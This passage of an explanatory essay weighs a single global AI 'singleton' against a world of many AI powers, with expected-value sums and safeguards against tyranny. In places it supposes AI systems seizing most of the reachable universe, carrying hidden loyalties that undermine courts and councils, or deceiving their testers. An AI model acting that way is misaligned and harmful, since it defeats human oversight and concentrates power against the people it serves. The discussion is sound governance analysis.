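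Caplan and the investor Peter Thiel worry about how people might come to accept such a government. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government that later turns totalitarian. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon, and would promise peace and safety. In the 1940s, fear of nuclear war did make world government attractive to serious people, but no government followed their advice, so fear may not be enough. Even if fear does lead people to accept a world government, the danger they fear may be real. Caplan accepts that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

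### The case for many powers

The positive case for many powers begins with doubts that power will end up in one place. In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a single dominant AI is less likely than many people assume. The AI researcher Richard Ngo also doubts that a unipolar world is the natural endpoint.

Millidge's argument turns on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to improve. If every leading system doubles its ability in a time *T*, a leader with a head start of *L* is

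2^(*L*/*T*)

times as capable as each rival. With a lead of six months and a doubling time of one month, the leader is 64 times as capable. With a doubling time of six months, it is only twice as capable. Suppose there are three equal rivals, and that they can simply add their strengths together. In the first case they have no chance, but in the second they outweigh the leader by three to two.

Millidge doesn't expect a small lead to snowball, because rivals can form coalitions against the leader. He compares the situation to strategy games, in which a player who gets slightly ahead could defeat any single opponent but faces an alliance of the others. He also expects doubling times to be fairly long, because training a new model takes months and extra computing power brings diminishing returns. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed weakens this argument a little,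 although one doubling is far from an explosion. Alliances are also harder to form in the real world than in games, where players can talk instantly and usually care only about winning.

A world of many AIs would allow trial and error. Millidge points out that hardly anyone in 2015 foresaw what the language models of the 2020s would be like, and that alignment researchers of the time would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 at the first attempt. They learned by working on weaker models first. If one early AI among many turned out badly, people could learn from it, and well-behaved AIs could help to contain it, much as a mostly law-abiding society contains its criminals. After a serious mistake with a singleton, there might be no chance to try again. But containment would be much harder if attack were easier than defence, since one hostile system with an engineered virus could do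 enormous damage before the others responded.

The technologist Ramez Naam makes a broader historical argument for a "plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI, over one in which a single AI keeps everyone safe. He says that plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. Past technologies such as the printing press caused accidents and abuses but improved life overall, while extreme concentrations of power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He would therefore put the burden of proof on supporters of a singleton. One of his readers objected by asking whether anyone would want a wonderful diversity of biological weapons. The historical record is good evidence about tyranny but weaker evidence about safety, because the printing press could not have ended civilisation.

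*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, lists further dangers in concentrating power. Ambitious people would compete fiercely to control the organisation at the top, and the ruthless might win. The organisation's few testers could miss a deception that thousands of outsiders would catch. The post also warns, as Rendall and his co-authors do, that rival states might attack before the leader became invincible.

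The post also suggests how many powers might solve coordination problems without a singleton. AI assistants could search for deals that benefit everyone and negotiate them with little effort. If the assistants could read one another's code, they could check in advance whether the other side would keep a deal. In the arms race described earlier, state A arms because it cannot trust B's promise of restraint. If A could see that the program controlling B's weapons would hold back as long as A's did, A could safely hold back too. But A would need to know that the code it had read was the code actually running and that B had no other weapons, which is the same inspection problem governments have long faced.

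Some AI developers have written a preference for spread-out power into their models' instructions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to respect people of many traditions and to be wary of making the world less diverse. They also ask it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, which is one safeguard that AI could remove by doing the work of those people. Claude is supposed to think of itself as one of them and refuse to take part, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, which would restore the safeguard.

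The safeguard has gaps. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, says that Claude's constitution doesn't govern the version Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow certain uses, including fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic set those limits itself, and its leaders could change them. A government that wanted obedient AI soldiers could also train its own.

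### How a world of many powers could fail

Competition can wear away good values even if everyone starts with them. This is the evolutionary future that Assadi describes, and Millidge accepts that it could happen among AIs. Suppose one group of AIs spends part of its income on human welfare and grows by 9% a year, while another spends everything on expansion and grows by 10%. If they start out equal, the second group will be nearly 100 times as large after 500 years, even if neither attacks the other. The generous AIs could prevent this by acting together to restrain the others, but they would need some of the powers of a singleton.

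Balances of power can also break. In ancient China, rival kingdoms formed several alliances against the state of Qin, but Qin bribed and divided them and conquered the last rival kingdom in 221 BC. Millidge sees a similar danger in the settlement of space. If one AI could stop its rivals from launching probes for long enough, it might claim most of the reachable universe while they remained alive on Earth. Settled regions would probably be easy to defend, so its rivals could never catch up.

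Choosing many powers may not prevent a singleton, which weakens the contrast between the two options. As in Bostrom's argument for an early, fair singleton, a world that declines to create one may later get a worse one from whoever wins a war or a race. People who prefer many powers therefore need a way to preserve the balance of power, as well as an argument for it.

### The break-even sum

A simple calculation can show how much risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20% in a world of many powers and 5% under a singleton. Count a good future as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. If the world of many powers has a good future whenever it avoids a catastrophe, its expected value is 0.8.

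The singleton avoids a catastrophe 95% of the time, but it may turn bad. Let *L* be the share of the future's value that people should expect to lose in this way, given that no other catastrophe happens. The singleton is worth 0.95 × (1 − *L*), and it is better when

0.95 × (1 − *L*) > 0.8, or *L* < 1 − 0.8/0.95 ≈ 0.158.

So the expected loss from the singleton turning bad must be below about 16% of the future's value. That limit is equivalent to a 16% chance of losing everything or a 32% chance of losing half. The limit is stricter if permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, as Caplan thinks it might be. If tyranny would be as bad as a good future is good, it would mean losing twice the future's value, so the chance of it would have to be below about 8%.

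Caplan estimated a 25% chance that a world with one country would come under a totalitarian regime lasting at least a thousand years. If such a regime destroyed all the future's value, that risk would be too high to accept, so a plausible guess can exceed the acceptable level. But the regime could still end, and Caplan had an ordinary world government in mind, so his estimate doesn't settle the question for every kind of singleton.

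The assumption that the world of many powers goes well if it survives is optimistic, since competition might erode its values or a tyrant might win. The table shows how large an expected loss from a bad singleton would be acceptable under other assumptions, with the singleton's own risk of catastrophe still at 5%.

| Catastrophe risk with many powers | No other loss with many powers | 10% of remaining value lost | 20% of remaining value lost |
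|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 24% |
| 20% | 16% | 24% | 33% |
| 40% | 37% | 43% | 49% |

The answer ranges from 5% to 49%, and nobody knows which cell is right. Two people could agree about the danger of tyranny and still disagree about a singleton, because one thinks the present world is much more dangerous than the other does.

The sum also leaves out the danger of creating the singleton. If doing so carried a separate 5% chance of a catastrophic war, the acceptable loss would fall from 16% to about 11%. The sum uses one value of *L* for all singletons, although the value would be very different for a republic and a dictatorship. It also assumes that people choose only once. If a world of many powers can unite later but a singleton cannot be undone, there is some reason to wait and learn more, though the extra catastrophe risk continues in the meantime.

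### Safeguards

A singleton's founders could try to reduce *L*. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within itself. If one region adopted a ruinous policy, its people could move, and other regions would provide examples of policies that worked. These options would replace several of the remedies lost when independent states disappear, but they would mainly protect people from bad regional governments. Totalitarian regimes hid the free world from their officials, and a tyrannical central government would have the same motive to abolish a free province. China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would stay the same for fifty years after 1997, but imposed a sweeping national security law in 2020.

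Dividing power at the centre is a more direct safeguard against tyranny. A would-be tyrant has to win over several bodies instead of one, and each has a reason to protect its own position. Control of the means of force has to be divided too. If a court, a council and a president all depended on AI from the same developer, a hidden loyalty in that AI could undermine all three, whatever the constitution said. Using AIs from different developers would make this harder, as it would for a guardian split into branches. The disadvantage is that bodies able to block a coup can usually block reforms too.

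An expiry date helps only if somebody can enforce it. The early Roman republic gave dictators at most six months in an emergency, and for about three centuries they stepped down. In 82 BC Sulla, who had captured Rome with his own army, took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life. The custom worked while no dictator was stronger than everyone else, but a singleton is by definition stronger than everyone else. An expiry date would be safer if the singleton's power lapsed unless others renewed it, as in Plan A, where chips need coded messages to keep working. The singleton would also have to be unable to build chips that work without those messages.

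Narrow mandates seem the most promising of these safeguards, because a singleton with less to decide can do less harm if it turns bad. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which an inspector might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, partly because mandates grow. For instance, a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of what countries now decide for themselves, since almost everything in an economy affects the environment. A ban on a few specific weapons would leave less room for such growth, though inspectors might still ask for wider powers each time somebody evaded them.

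A narrow singleton would also prevent fewer catastrophes, so its founders would be accepting more risk of catastrophe in return for less risk from the singleton itself. Suppose that a broad singleton cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% but has an expected loss of 15% from turning bad. Its expected value is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, barely better than the 0.80 of a world with many powers. If a narrow singleton cuts the risk only to 10% but has an expected loss of 3%, its expected value is 0.90 × 0.97, or about 0.87. With these invented numbers, the narrow singleton is the better choice.
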